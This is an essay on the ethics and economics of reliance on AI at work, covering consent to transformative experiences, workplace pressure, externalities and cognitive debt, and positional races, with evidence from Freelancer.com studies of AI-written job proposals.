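Under the Mental Capacity Act, which sets the legal test of capacity in England and Wales, a patient must be able to understand the information relevant to a decision, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Almost everyone who uses AI at work would pass. But the test is about whether someone can weigh the options by their existing values, so it doesn't address choices that will change those values.

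The philosopher L. A. Paul, who made this problem well known, illustrates it in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) with an offer from Dracula to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted recommends it warmly and says that a human can't understand what is so good about it. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something they could only learn by having it and also changes what they care about most deeply. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child.

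The argument then runs as follows:

1. People usually try to make big personal choices by imagining what each option would be like and picking the one they would prefer.
2. If an option is transformative, they can't know what it would be like until they have chosen it.
3. They also don't know what they will care about afterwards, so they can't tell by which standards their future self will judge the result.
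4. They therefore can't make the choice rationally in the usual way, however carefully they think about it.

Suppose the analyst enjoys working through accounts alone and would rate that life 7 out of 10, and a life supervising an agent 4. After two years with the agent, the analyst finds accounts tedious and reverses the scores. The later self sincerely endorses the decision to use the agent, but the earlier self would have regretted it. It isn't obvious whose judgment should count. As with the vampires, users' satisfaction is weak evidence that they chose well, because the system may have helped to produce it.

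Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several of their replies. Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Kind argues that people with good imaginations can use familiar experiences to imagine unfamiliar ones. This seems right for much AI use. The analyst has delegated work to juniors before, and supervising an agent is probably not very different.

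Other people's reports might help too, at least by giving the odds. Tubig and Klein (2024), in *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience*, accept that enhancing cognition through brain stimulation can be transformative, but think testimony from people with close experience of dementia can still inform the choice. Moss raises a problem with relying on odds. If half of all users are glad they accepted, a person can't conclude that their own chance is 50% unless they know they aren't in a group with different odds.

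The first trial of an implant that warned people of epileptic seizures shows how much this can matter. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of its 15 participants. Four said the device gave them more confidence, and one of these, Patient 6, said that with it "I found myself". Patient 3, however, became depressed. She had always pretended that her epilepsy didn't exist, and the constant beeping and red lights made her feel "sick all the time". Gilbert and colleagues suggest that doctors might be justified in refusing such implants to people who already struggle with how they see their illness. Patient 3 may therefore have belonged to the kind of group Moss has in mind, but nobody could have known this before the first trial.

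Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023), in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, argue that informed consent is "unequal to the task" when a treatment may transform the patient. A commentary on a BMJ blog replies that informed consent has never required people to know who they will become, only to understand and freely weigh the relevant clinical information. The reply is convincing as an account of what doctors may do, since nobody could consent to anything important if they had to know who they would become. But surgeons are not supposed to gain from making patients want more surgery, and the reply is less reassuring where a company profits from changing people's preferences and can design its product to do so.

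### Consent in stages

Paul's discussion points to a partial solution. If an experience is easy to undo, people can try it and see. This suggests asking for consent in stages, starting with uses that are easy to reverse and asking again before each deeper use. The analyst could let the agent summarise filings for three months, then draft, and only later propose ratings.

A review is more informative when the system is off. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, develop this idea for deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted device sends current into the brain, most often to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. The current can change a patient's mood and attitude to risk, but its effects mostly wear off within hours of switching it off. They propose asking patients about future treatment twice, once with the device on and once with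 it off. If the answers match, doctors can treat the choice as independent of the stimulation.

Ruth, an invented patient, has bowel cancer and must choose between a simple operation that would leave the cancer in place and a harder one that might remove it. When her stimulator is on, her mood is low and the harder operation seems unbearable, but when it is off, she feels able to manage it. She passes the legal test of capacity both times, so the test alone would not reveal the difference.

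In one reported case, a man with Parkinson's disease could not make decisions whenever his stimulator was on, and he had to live in a psychiatric hospital. His doctors switched it off to ask what he wanted. With it off, he had severe symptoms, and he chose to have it switched on again and spend his life in the hospital.

The analyst could do something similar by working without the agent for a month each year before deciding whether to keep using it. It would also help to write down, before first using the agent, what would count as a reason to stop, because the analyst's original preferences may have disappeared by the time of the review and would otherwise not be considered.

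Neither check is perfect. Switching off a stimulator does not return the brain to its original state, and a month without the agent would not restore the analyst's old habits or tastes. The month might also feel worse than working unaided ever did, if deadlines now assume that everyone has an agent. A strong wish to switch the agent back on could mean that it is valuable or merely that stopping is unpleasant. When the two answers conflict, a cautious policy would be to stay at the current stage rather than move to one that is harder to leave.

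Staged consent also requires someone to notice that a stage has begun. Paul observes that love can transform a person through a long series of steps, such as a coffee and then a dinner, none transformative by itself. Reliance on AI often grows in the same way. The analyst may never decide to stop forming independent views, so there may be no obvious moment to ask for consent.

### Voluntariness and pressure at work

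Having only bad options does not by itself make a choice involuntary; where the pressure comes from matters more. The man with Parkinson's disease had two terrible options, but nobody was using them to control him, and it would be perverse to say he couldn't consent.

A threat makes refusing worse than it would otherwise have been, whereas an offer adds an option and leaves refusing as it was. A refusal can also be costly without anyone making a threat, because of what other people happen to be doing. All three can occur at the investment firm:

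- The firm tells an analyst who has written reports unaided for years to use the agent or lose the job. This looks like a threat.
- The firm promises a bonus to anyone who tries the agent for six months. This is an offer, and staff who decline keep everything they had.
- The firm leaves everyone free to choose, but colleagues with agents write twice as many reports and get the promotions. Refusing is costly, but nobody has threatened anyone.

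Whether something is a threat depends on what one compares it with. The philosopher Robert Nozick noticed in the 1960s that one could compare it with what would normally have happened or with what morally ought to happen, and that the two comparisons can give different answers. The first analyst faces a threat compared with what would normally have happened, since they would otherwise have kept the job on the old terms. But employers often change the tools of a job. A firm that insisted on spreadsheets in 1990 did not wrong the accountants who preferred paper, because they had no right to go on using it.

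An employee who must use AI or lose the job consents in a limited sense, if the employer is entitled to make the demand. An employer can reasonably decide how staff produce reports during working hours, and an employee who stays has accepted that as a term of the job. But their agreement is poor evidence that they think the arrangement is good for them, and it doesn't cover effects the employer failed to mention, such as a loss of skill that would make it harder to find work elsewhere.

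An employer's demand is more likely to invalidate consent the further it reaches into the employee's life. An employer has no right to decide what goes into an employee's brain, so "get an implant or leave" would be a wrongful threat even with a generous salary, and an employee who agreed under that threat would not have validly consented. Requiring a wearable that records conversations all day, including at home, seems closer to requiring an implant than to requiring a spreadsheet. An employee's savings and chances of finding another job also matter because they determine how much force a wrongful threat has.

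Pressure to consent is harder to deal with when it comes from the disadvantages of refusing, because there is nobody to tell to stop. Bublitz and colleagues expect that people could come under pressure to accept risks to their health and integrity to stay competitive at work, as athletes do with doping. Each worker could give consent that meets every usual standard and still wish that none of them had faced the choice.

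### Withdrawal and the loss of a device

The right to withdraw lets people stop using a technology, but it doesn't help those who want to continue when the supplier stops providing it. Some of the best-documented harms have happened to people in that position.

Patient R had an implant that warned her of seizures, but she lost it when its maker, NeuroVista, ran short of money. She is probably Patient 6 in the interviews by Gilbert and colleagues. Patient 6 said that with the device she could bake and shower safely, slept better and no longer had to plan around what might happen. It had felt alien at first, she said, but "it became me". By her account, then, losing the device meant losing part of the person she had become, as well as the warnings.

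The American company Second Sight made retinal implants that gave blind people a crude form of artificial vision through a camera mounted on glasses. The journalists Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that the company had stopped supporting the technology after coming close to bankruptcy, leaving more than 350 users without a reliable source of repairs or replacement parts. Users whose equipment still worked could keep using it, but a single broken part could permanently end their artificial vision and leave a useless implant in the eye.

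An implant that no longer works can still cause harm. *Mind the gap* notes that it may shift position or prevent someone from having an MRI scan, and that removing it means another operation with its own risks. The *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes how people can be left with such an implant after a trial. Insurers may refuse to pay for maintenance because the device is still experimental, while the maker may discontinue the hardware or software it needs, or go out of business. Participants can then lose abilities that the device had restored, or see a severe illness return.

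Losing an AI model is usually much less serious than losing restored sight. A user whose favourite model disappears, as GPT-4o did, needs no surgery and can open another model the same day. They may still lose a familiar way of working and, if they can't export it, a long record of past conversations. That could be a real loss for someone who relied on the model to cope with daily life, but it is rarely as complete.

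In one respect, though, the analyst could be worse off than Patient R. Patient R's implant gave her warnings she had never had before, so losing it returned her to something like her earlier condition, but with added grief. If the analyst's skill at reading accounts fades through disuse, losing the agent would leave them less capable than before they started using it. They could withdraw at any time, but they could not return to the position they were in when they first consented. It is uncertain how often this happens. Bublitz and colleagues list the weakening of cognitive abilities among the main concerns about digital technology, but call the evidence on many such effects inconclusive.

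### What better consent can repair

Some of these defects have fairly practical remedies. A vendor could tell users which long-term effects are still unknown, and ask for consent again before an update that changes the agent's goals. The firm could schedule periods of unaided work, which would preserve skills and allow an honest review. It could also let staff decline without penalty where the work allows. An implant maker could set aside money for maintenance before the first operation. This would have helped Patient R more than a longer consent form, because her problem was not a lack of information.

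Other defects would remain. Nobody can disclose an undiscovered effect, and the bookshop experiment suggests that people can read a warning and still choose much as they would have without it. Better consent also would not reduce the disadvantage of refusing for someone whose competitors have all accepted.

Even perfect consent would bind only the person who gives it. A person who consents gives up a claim of their own, such as a claim against a vendor for known risks, and nobody can give up someone else's claim. The analyst can accept the risk of becoming a worse judge of companies, but can't accept the clients' risk of getting worse ratings. The firm could ask the clients directly, but it could hardly ask everyone whose details are in its files, and the analyst's consent can't replace theirs.

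## When do effects on other people justify limiting a choice?

Some people who never consented to a choice have better objections to it than others. In *Externalities*, an entry in a libertarian encyclopedia, the law professor Alexander Volokh points out that some people's happiness depends on how income is distributed, or on whether anyone develops the Grand Canyon. Similarly, a client might be unhappy just to know that a machine drafts the analyst's reports, but few people would think this a good enough reason to stop the analyst from using it.

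Suppose the agent leaves three people worse off, each in a different way:

- It copies a client's private records to an outside server. The client had a right to keep them private, so this is a rights violation.
- It introduces small errors into published reports, and outside investors who rely on them lose money. These investors may have no right to accurate reports from a firm they don't pay, but neither the analyst nor the firm bears their loss. This is unpriced damage.
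- It helps the analyst win the promotion that the colleague wanted. This is a loss from fair competition.

Almost everyone who defends individual choice would let the state prevent the leak. Most would also accept some action against unpriced damage, such as pollution. Endörfer (2021), in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, imagines a drug company that dumps toxic waste into a river and damages the livers of villagers downstream. Because the company uses the river for free, its drugs are too cheap and it makes too many of them. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing such a company by the amount of the damage, so that it takes the villagers' loss into account. People disagree much more about losses from competition.

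### Should losses from competition count?

Endörfer illustrates such a loss with Ann, who makes her living selling apples at a weekly market. A company opens a stall next to hers with good, cheap pears, and she loses all her customers. Ann may be as badly off as the villagers, but most people hesitate to say that the state should stop the company.

Economists call Ann's loss a pecuniary externality because it reaches her through prices. When competition pushes a price down, sellers lose money but buyers gain at least as much. In a perfectly competitive market, the change therefore makes some people richer and others poorer without wasting anything. Volokh counts only effects outside the market as externalities, so he calls such an effect "not a proper externality". A tax on the pears would protect Ann only by making fruit more expensive for everyone else. Mill defended the winner in an overcrowded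 profession on similar grounds, arguing that people in general do better if competitors can pursue their aims without worrying about who will be disappointed.

Endörfer also discusses three defences that don't depend on efficiency. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that someone who invents a machine for making cheap lace doesn't infringe the rights of a person who makes lace by hand, since the inventor never touches that person's lace. Friedrich Hayek argued that people who have profited from the market have agreed to take part in it and must accept the results. Others say that a welfare state already compensates the losers.

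Endörfer rejects all of these arguments. To show that efficiency doesn't excuse a harm, he imagines that Alice would pay $50 to break Bob's legs and Bob would pay $60 to keep them intact. Bob gives her $51 to leave him alone, which is an efficient bargain. If efficiency were enough, the state would have no reason to protect Bob. One could reply that Alice had no right to threaten him, but then the argument depends on which rights are just, and Endörfer doubts that a system of property rights is just if it lets Ann starve. He also denies that Ann consented to her loss because she could have switched to selling lemons. The villagers could have moved away too, and nobody thinks they agreed to the pollution by staying. Finally, he objects that unemployment benefits make all taxpayers pay for a loss that the pear company and its customers caused.

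This is a good case against ignoring competitive losses altogether, but it doesn't help the colleague much. Endörfer counts only severe losses of welfare as harms, and he thinks they give the state a reason to act that other reasons can outweigh. Missing one promotion is rarely that severe, but a whole occupation losing its income within a few years might be. Even then, helping the people who lose out often seems better than restricting those who gain. Charging taxpayers for this help is also not obviously unfair, since nearly all of them benefit from competition as customers.

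### Contests that waste what people put in

The economist Robert Frank (2004) raises a different objection in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, which applies even when nobody is ruined. He describes job candidates who buy expensive suits for their interviews. The first to buy one gains an advantage, so the others buy them too. Once everyone has a better suit, each candidate has the same chance of the job as before and less money. Ann's loss at least came with cheaper fruit for her customers, whereas the employer gets nothing from the suits.

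Frank's later paper, *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), explains when this kind of race occurs. Most people say they would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday where others have six than two weeks where others have one. So they care more about rank in housing than in holidays, and they will give up free time to get a bigger house. When everyone does this, they all lose free time and the ranking stays the same. If people cared equally about their rank in both, there would be no race, because losing rank in holidays would hurt as much as gaining rank in housing helped.

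Frank's critics doubt that this is a market failure. *Robert Frank on context externalities and positional goods* (Conversable Economist, 2012) describes feeling "queasy" about treating social pressures as externalities that a tax could correct. One worry is that this would reward envy. Frank replies that a job candidate in a cheap suit can lose the job without envying anyone, and that parents who buy a smaller house may have to send their children to a worse school.

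His evidence that these costs are large is suggestive. For each of 181 US school districts, he divided the income of a family at the 95th percentile by that of the median family. Where this ratio was one unit higher, the median house cost about $38,000 more, after adjusting for median income and a few other differences. That would be a big effect, since the average across districts was just under $125,000. But unequal districts may also have scarcer land or better jobs nearby, which could explain the higher prices.

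Libertarians have a further objection that would apply even if Frank's evidence were perfect. Volokh discusses a shorter working day that would make everyone better off if all workers adopted it. Workers are unlikely to do so voluntarily, because anyone who kept working long hours while the others stopped would profit. Mill thought a law could solve this problem, but Volokh doubts that libertarians can accept one unless every worker actually consents. Requiring unanimity seems too strict, since a single holdout could then block the law for everyone else. Still, people who sincerely prefer long hours would lose something under the law, and its supporters have to weigh that loss against its benefits.

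The analyst's agent could resemble either the pears or the suits. If it makes the reports more accurate, clients gain while the colleague loses. If it only lets the analyst produce more reports than the colleague, and nobody reads the extra ones, both could end up working harder for the same chance of promotion. Both effects probably occur in real workplaces, and finding out which is larger requires studying particular contests, such as hiring.

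### The gap between private and social choice

In both unpriced damage and wasteful contests, the person choosing gives less weight to some harm than society would. A simple model shows how much difference this can make.

Let *a* be the share of their thinking that a user hands over to AI, from 0 to 1. The benefit is *a* − *a*²/2, so each additional task helps less than the last, as it would if the user delegated the most suitable tasks first. The user keeps 1 − *a* of their unaided skill, and each unit of skill is worth β. The total value is

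V(*a*) = *a* − *a*²/2 + β(1 − *a*).

Increasing AI use adds benefit at the rate 1 − *a* and reduces skill at the rate β. The best level of use is *a* = 1 − β, where the two rates are equal.

Suppose unaided skill is worth 0.2 to the user but 0.5 to society, which includes the juniors who learn from it and the clients who need it when the AI fails. The user then picks a level of 0.8, while the level best for society is 0.5. These numbers are illustrative.

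| Level of AI use | Value to the user | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a ban) | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 (society's best) | 0.475 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 (the user's choice) | 0.520 | 0.580 |

If the user is left alone, society loses 0.625 − 0.580 = 0.045. A charge of 0.3 per unit of AI use would eliminate this loss, because the user would then lose 0.2 in skill and pay 0.3 in money for each unit, and would stop at 0.5. The charge is not a loss to society, since the government can spend it or give it back.

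A ban would be worse than free choice because it would prevent worthwhile use along with the rest. Society would lose 0.125, nearly three times as much as under free choice. With the user's value still at 0.2, a ban would be better than free choice only if society valued unaided skill at more than 0.6.

The loss from free choice is half the square of the gap between the two values. Halving the gap from 0.3 to 0.15 therefore cuts the loss by three quarters, to about 0.011, which may be less than it costs to run any scheme. A regulator also has to estimate the gap reasonably well, because a charge of 0.3 does more good than harm only if the true gap is greater than 0.15.

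Battu's *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (2026) develops a fuller model with the same basic structure. Workers maintain their ability to handle unfamiliar problems by exploring, which means diagnosing, testing and revising for themselves. Users and society get the same current benefit from AI, but users give less weight than society does to this future ability, so they adopt too much of any AI that replaces exploration. Using AI that encourages exploration, for instance by asking for the user's own diagnosis first, builds this ability, so the case for a charge disappears. A charge on all AI use would therefore discourage some uses that a regulator should want.

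### Meng's model of cognitive debt

Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, a preliminary paper, offers a more detailed account of where the gap comes from. In the model, each person has two stocks. Cognitive capital is their unaided ability to reason, check work and apply knowledge to new problems. Cognitive debt is the accumulated AI-assisted work that they could not reproduce, check or correct by themselves. The stocks change from one period to the next as follows, where *a* is again the share of thinking handed to AI and *x* is deliberate practice:

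next capital = (1 − δ) × capital + ℓ(1 − *a*) + ν*x*

next debt = (1 + r) × debt + d(*a*) − ρ*x*

Capital fades at the rate δ, and people rebuild it through unaided work, ℓ(1 − *a*), and practice. AI use adds new debt, d(*a*), and practice reduces it. The parameters ν and ρ measure how well practice rebuilds capital and reduces debt. Existing debt also grows at the rate r, because gaps in understanding make it harder to learn more and to notice errors. At the 10% rate in Meng's simulations, existing debt doubles in a little over seven periods if nothing reduces it.

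The debt is invisible in normal times, when a person's output is their capital multiplied by a factor that rises with AI use. Under stress, such as an outage, an unfamiliar problem or an audit, the AI helps less and output falls in proportion to the debt. The analyst might approve hundreds of ratings without fully understanding them and suffer no consequences until a company collapses and someone asks for the reasoning.

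In Meng's model, people estimate the risk of a crisis from how often they have seen one. Each quiet period makes them more confident, so they use more AI, and society's debt grows relative to its capital. This makes a crisis more likely as people come to expect it less. The idea comes from the economist Hyman Minsky's work on financial instability.

Meng identifies three externalities, each of which leads people to use more AI than is best for society:

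- Systemic risk: each person's AI use slightly raises the chance of a failure that hits many users at once, and most of the damage falls on others.
- Loss of a public good: society relies on having enough people who can catch AI errors and train the next generation, but each user considers only what their own skill is worth to them.
- An arms race: when average output rises, employers expect more from everyone, which pushes others to use AI too.

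The best tax on AI use equals the sum of these three external costs. The public-good part is similar to the difference between 0.2 and 0.5 in the simple example. Meng argues that the tax should rise in quiet periods, because debt is building up then, and when a few companies supply most of the AI, because more users would then fail together. Professional exams taken without AI could have some of the same effect by forcing people to practise.

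These conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions. Every effect on others in the model is harmful, so its finding that people use too much AI is unsurprising. The model predicts rising danger only if debt grows faster than skill fades and people learn about risk solely from past crises. Meng accepts that someone who understood how the risk arises would not necessarily become more confident in quiet periods.

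Meng also assumes that skill multiplies the benefit of AI, so a person with no skill gets nothing from it. The most skilled people therefore use it most, and they can eventually become less capable than people who started with less skill. If AI instead helps less skilled people more, as it seems to in some tasks, those people would lose skill faster. According to Meng, the result that people use too much AI would still hold.

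Meng's assumptions about AI quality are harder to accept. Meng assumes that quality falls as reliance grows, partly because AI systems end up training on AI-generated text, but so far they have improved while their use has spread. In Meng's model, better AI affects the risk of a crisis only by encouraging people to use more of it, which raises the risk. In reality, a system that makes fewer serious errors should cause fewer emergencies, at least up to the point where people stop checking it.

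The arms-race part of the tax also looks doubtful. In the equilibrium that Meng solves, everyone produces the same amount, so nobody incurs a penalty for falling behind. Meng notes that people choose as they would if there were no penalty, so it is unclear why the government should tax them for a pressure that has not changed what they do. Frank's example of the suits shows that such pressure can be real, but this version of the model doesn't establish how large the tax on it should be.

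Meng did not fit the model to data and calls the size of the problem an open question. The main evidence for the model is an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants using AI did worse than those without it on a problem beyond the AI's abilities. This is evidence that people can trust AI too much on a given task, but it doesn't show that their skills fade over years, which is what the model's two stocks describe.

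### Benefits to others and a duty to use AI

If harm to others can justify a tax, benefits to others can justify a subsidy. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, argue that society as a whole can gain when individuals think better. Anomaly and Jones (2020), in *Cognitive Enhancement and Network Effects*, argue that traits like intelligence help people cooperate, which makes a society more trusting and prosperous. Their argument applies only partly to AI, because they are writing about parents who influence their children's genes. Unlike someone who inherits better judgement, someone who gets it from an AI system may be no better at cooperating when the system is off.

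AI use can also benefit others directly. Suppose each unit of the analyst's use gives clients 0.3 worth of better advice. The best level of use for society then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which the analyst would choose anyway, so the right charge is zero. If clients gain 0.4 per unit instead, the best level is 0.9, and the government should pay the analyst 0.1 per unit to use more. Anyone who supports a tax because of lost skill therefore has to measure these benefits too.

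In some jobs, the benefits to other people might create a duty to use an enhancement. In The Hastings Center's *Sports Enhancement*, the bioethicist Thomas Murray imagines a fairly harmless drug that steadies a neurosurgeon's hand, so that patients heal faster and with fewer complications. He thinks the ethical question would be whether surgeons are required to take it. The same question would apply to an AI system that warned surgeons of mistakes.

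There is a good case that surgeons have a duty to make an operation safer when they easily can. They choose a job in which other people's lives depend on them, and an unconscious patient can't protect themselves, so a surgeon who refuses needs a better reason than personal preference. But the duty comes from the job, so a surgeon who objects could meet it by no longer doing those operations. The duty would also be much harder to justify if it required a brain implant, because the burden on the surgeon would be far greater.

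Reliance on AI can also make the same patients less safe. In an invented example, surgeons have serious complications in 5% of operations without AI and in 4% when the AI works. When it fails, surgeons who are used to it have complications in 15% of operations. If the AI fails in 2% of operations, 1,000 patients suffer about 42 complications instead of 50. If it fails in more than about 9%, patients would be safer without it. A duty to use AI therefore depends on how reliable it is and how well surgeons keep up their skills.

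A duty to use AI also need not require deep integration with it. The analyst could write a rating unaided and then ask the agent to look for mistakes. Clients would get much of the benefit, and the analyst would keep practising. This suggests that professional standards should usually require a check or a level of accuracy, and let people decide how much of their thinking to hand over.

### A four-part test

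Frank accepts Mill's view that only harm to others can justify a restriction, but adds that harm is not sufficient. Free societies allow most insults, for example, although an insult usually hurts its target more than it pleases the speaker. One has to compare the harm of the act with the harm of restricting it. Four questions help with this comparison:

1. How large is the effect on other people?
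2. Did they agree to it, or can they easily avoid it?
3. Can it be reversed?
4. Would a milder remedy work?

Any estimate of an effect's size should include everyone the effect reaches. In *The silent accumulation*, Šucha (2026) compares everyday AI systems to pollutants such as lead, which regulators once thought safe at low levels. Each system might have a negligible effect on attention or judgement, but their combined effect could be large. This is a reason to measure the total effect, but not to assume that it is large. Šucha calls the paper's claims about whole populations speculative.

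Agreement matters because someone who knowingly accepts a risk has a weaker complaint. The ease of avoiding an effect matters for a different reason, which Frank takes from the economist Ronald Coase. If a factory's noise disturbs a doctor next door and the two can't negotiate, Coase thought the burden should fall on whoever can adjust more cheaply, which might mean the doctor moves. This is sensible for minor nuisances, but Endörfer is right that being able to leave is not the same as agreeing. When an act violates someone's rights, they shouldn't have to avoid it just because doing so would be cheap.

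Effects that are hard to reverse justify earlier action, since waiting for better evidence may mean acting too late. In Battu's model, workers whose ability to explore falls below a critical point don't recover without retraining, even if they stop using AI. With Battu's illustrative numbers, however, this point is only about 5% of maximum ability. Workers who are just out of practice would be well above it, so the model gives little reason to treat every decline from lack of practice as permanent.

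Frank prefers taxes to bans because people with a strong reason to continue can pay the tax and continue. Even a tax may be unnecessary if people can agree on standards among themselves. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that delegating to AI without enough checking can suit each user while lowering standards for everyone, and that shared norms and institutions can help prevent this. A firm could require analysts to be able to explain any rating they approve. But a milder remedy is preferable only if it works, and norms tend to be weakest where breaking them is profitable and hard to detect.

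The people whose details are in the firm's files have a strong claim under this test. A leak could affect thousands of them, they never agreed to the agent's access, and nobody can make stolen records private again. Still, keeping the agent out of those files might be enough, without banning it altogether. The colleague's claim is weaker, because competing for promotion is part of the job and another chance may come. It would be stronger if every analyst had to give up something valuable just to keep up with the others.

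## Does AI reliance set off a race for relative advantage?

Analysts who use AI to keep up with one another could all give something up and gain nothing, depending on what they are competing for. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch observed that a growing economy can supply everyone with more food and furniture, but not with a better-than-average job, which is a positional good. He expected competition for positional goods to intensify as other things became plentiful. He compared the competitors to people standing on tiptoe, which gives one person a better view but helps nobody if everyone does it.

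Frank's job candidates who buy expensive suits have the same problem. They are on a positional treadmill, a competition in which everyone gives something up for an advantage that disappears once all have done so. With AI, people might give up money for a subscription, time to learn a tool, or skills that fade through disuse.

### Two applicants for one job

Suppose two equally able applicants want a job that is worth 100 to each of them. If neither integrates with AI, each has an even chance of getting the job, for an expected payoff of 50. Integrating costs 10. An applicant who integrates alone gets the job 80% of the time, but if both integrate, the chances are even again. The table gives the first applicant's expected payoff, then the second's.

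| | Second applicant does not integrate | Second applicant integrates |
|---|---|---|
| First applicant does not integrate | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| First applicant integrates | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

Integrating raises the first applicant's payoff from 50 to 70 if the second stays out, and from 20 to 40 if the second integrates. It is therefore the best reply to either choice, and the same is true for the second applicant. Both integrate and get 40, although they would have had 50 each if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. An informal agreement not to integrate would be fragile, because whoever broke it would gain 20. The philosopher Eric Chwang defends a ban on doping in sport with an argument of similar form.

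AI may also give each user a direct benefit, g, whether or not they win the job, such as time saved on other work. If both integrate, each ends up with 40 + g instead of 50, so the race is wasteful only if g is below 10. If g is 4, each loses 6, and if g is 15, each gains 5. They integrate in either case, so we can't tell from widespread adoption alone whether a race is wasteful.

The job's value matters too. An extra 30% chance of a job worth 100 is worth 30, so each applicant would accept any cost below 30 + g, even if g were tiny. If the job were worth 1,000, the better odds alone would justify a cost of up to 300.

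Benefits to people outside the competition also count. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models academic research assistants competing for places on doctoral programmes. When a professor uses AI to raise one assistant's output, every other candidate's chance of admission falls, and competition cancels out the gains. But if the extra research has any value, its readers benefit, and the candidates' payoffs don't include that benefit.

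### What happened to cover letters

In the game, the applicants are equally able, so the employer does equally well whoever wins. Real employers want the better applicant, and AI can change how easily they find that person.

The usual theory of signals comes from the economist Michael Spence. A signal, such as a degree or a good cover letter, can reveal ability if able people find it easier to produce. Someone who understands a job can tailor a letter to it fairly quickly, whereas someone who doesn't would need far more effort. If AI can write the letter for either of them in seconds, it may no longer reveal much about their ability.

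Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short digital jobs and freelancers apply with a written proposal and a price. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT's release, to July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the job, and measured effort as the time between a freelancer's first click on the job post and their application.

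Before ChatGPT, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

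To work out who loses from this, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated it without written proposals. In the table, surplus means what people gain from the market minus their costs.

| Outcome in the simulated market | Change |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | 19% less often |
| Hiring of the least able fifth of workers | 14% more often |
| Average wages | 5% lower |
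| Workers' surplus | 4% lower |
| Employers' surplus | less than 1% higher |
| Total surplus | 1% lower |

Able workers lose partly because employers can't recognise them. They also tend to charge more, which hurts them once employers compare workers mainly on price. Employers end up with less able workers but pay them less, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

The total loss is small considering how much the pattern of hiring changes. One reason is that freelancers no longer spend time on proposals. Writing them was already a kind of race, since freelancers did it partly to look better than other applicants, and AI reduced the effort it took. The simulation is also an extreme case, because real employers can look for other evidence. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* reports some of Galdin's suggestions, including live tests and paying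 someone to do the first 10% of a job before offering them the rest.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines how employers on the same site responded in practice. In April 2023, Freelancer.com launched a tool that wrote a tailored letter in one click, but only for members on certain paid plans. Employers couldn't see who had used it. The paper compares how outcomes changed for freelancers with and without access.

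Access to the tool raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 0.43 percentage points. Using the tool raised it by an estimated 3.56 points, from an average of about 7%. These results are statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the effect tapered off after two months. The estimates for job offers were too imprecise to show whether the tool affected them.

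The change in the market as a whole was clearer. Across 5.5 million letters, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51% after the launch, even though the tool wrote only about 17% of the letters. The correlation with job offers fell by 79%. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so the site's tool may not have caused all of these declines. Employers gave somewhat more weight to freelancers' past reviews, and there was no sign of a change in the total number of hires.

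These results resemble the two-applicant game, with a short-lived advantage for users and a fixed number of jobs to share. But comparing users with non-users can't show how much, if any, of the 0.43-point advantage came from callbacks that non-users lost.

Relying on past reviews favours established workers, as Cui and colleagues note, and newcomers have no reviews to show. It may also fail to identify the best people. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3% of the variation in ability.

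Freelancers may also be racing to send more applications. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, while an application's chance of success fell by 55%. Freelancers don't seem to have worked much harder. Each sent about 13 applications instead of 10, and the average time per application fell from about one and a half minutes to just over one. Employers probably took on more of the extra work, since they had twice as many proposals to read. AI is only one possible cause, because applications from people who had never won a job on the site also became more common.

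A tool may give its users no advantage. *Labor market signals* (2026), a Tilburg University paper based on two field experiments, found that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. Applicants who wrongly expect AI to raise their chances from 50% to 80% are giving something up for an advantage that doesn't exist, so a mistaken belief could be enough to start a race.

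### When AI makes a signal more informative

AI can make a signal more or less informative. Suppose an expert's pitch rates 7 out of 10 and a novice's rates 4. If AI raises both to 8, an employer can no longer tell them apart. If it raises the expert's to 10 and the novice's to 5, the gap grows from 3 points to 5 and the employer has an easier choice.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) derives this result in a formal model, where it depends on the covariance between a person's expertise and the boost they get from AI. Pitches don't become more informative if AI helps experts only slightly more than others, because some people are better at using AI and employers can mistake that skill for expertise.

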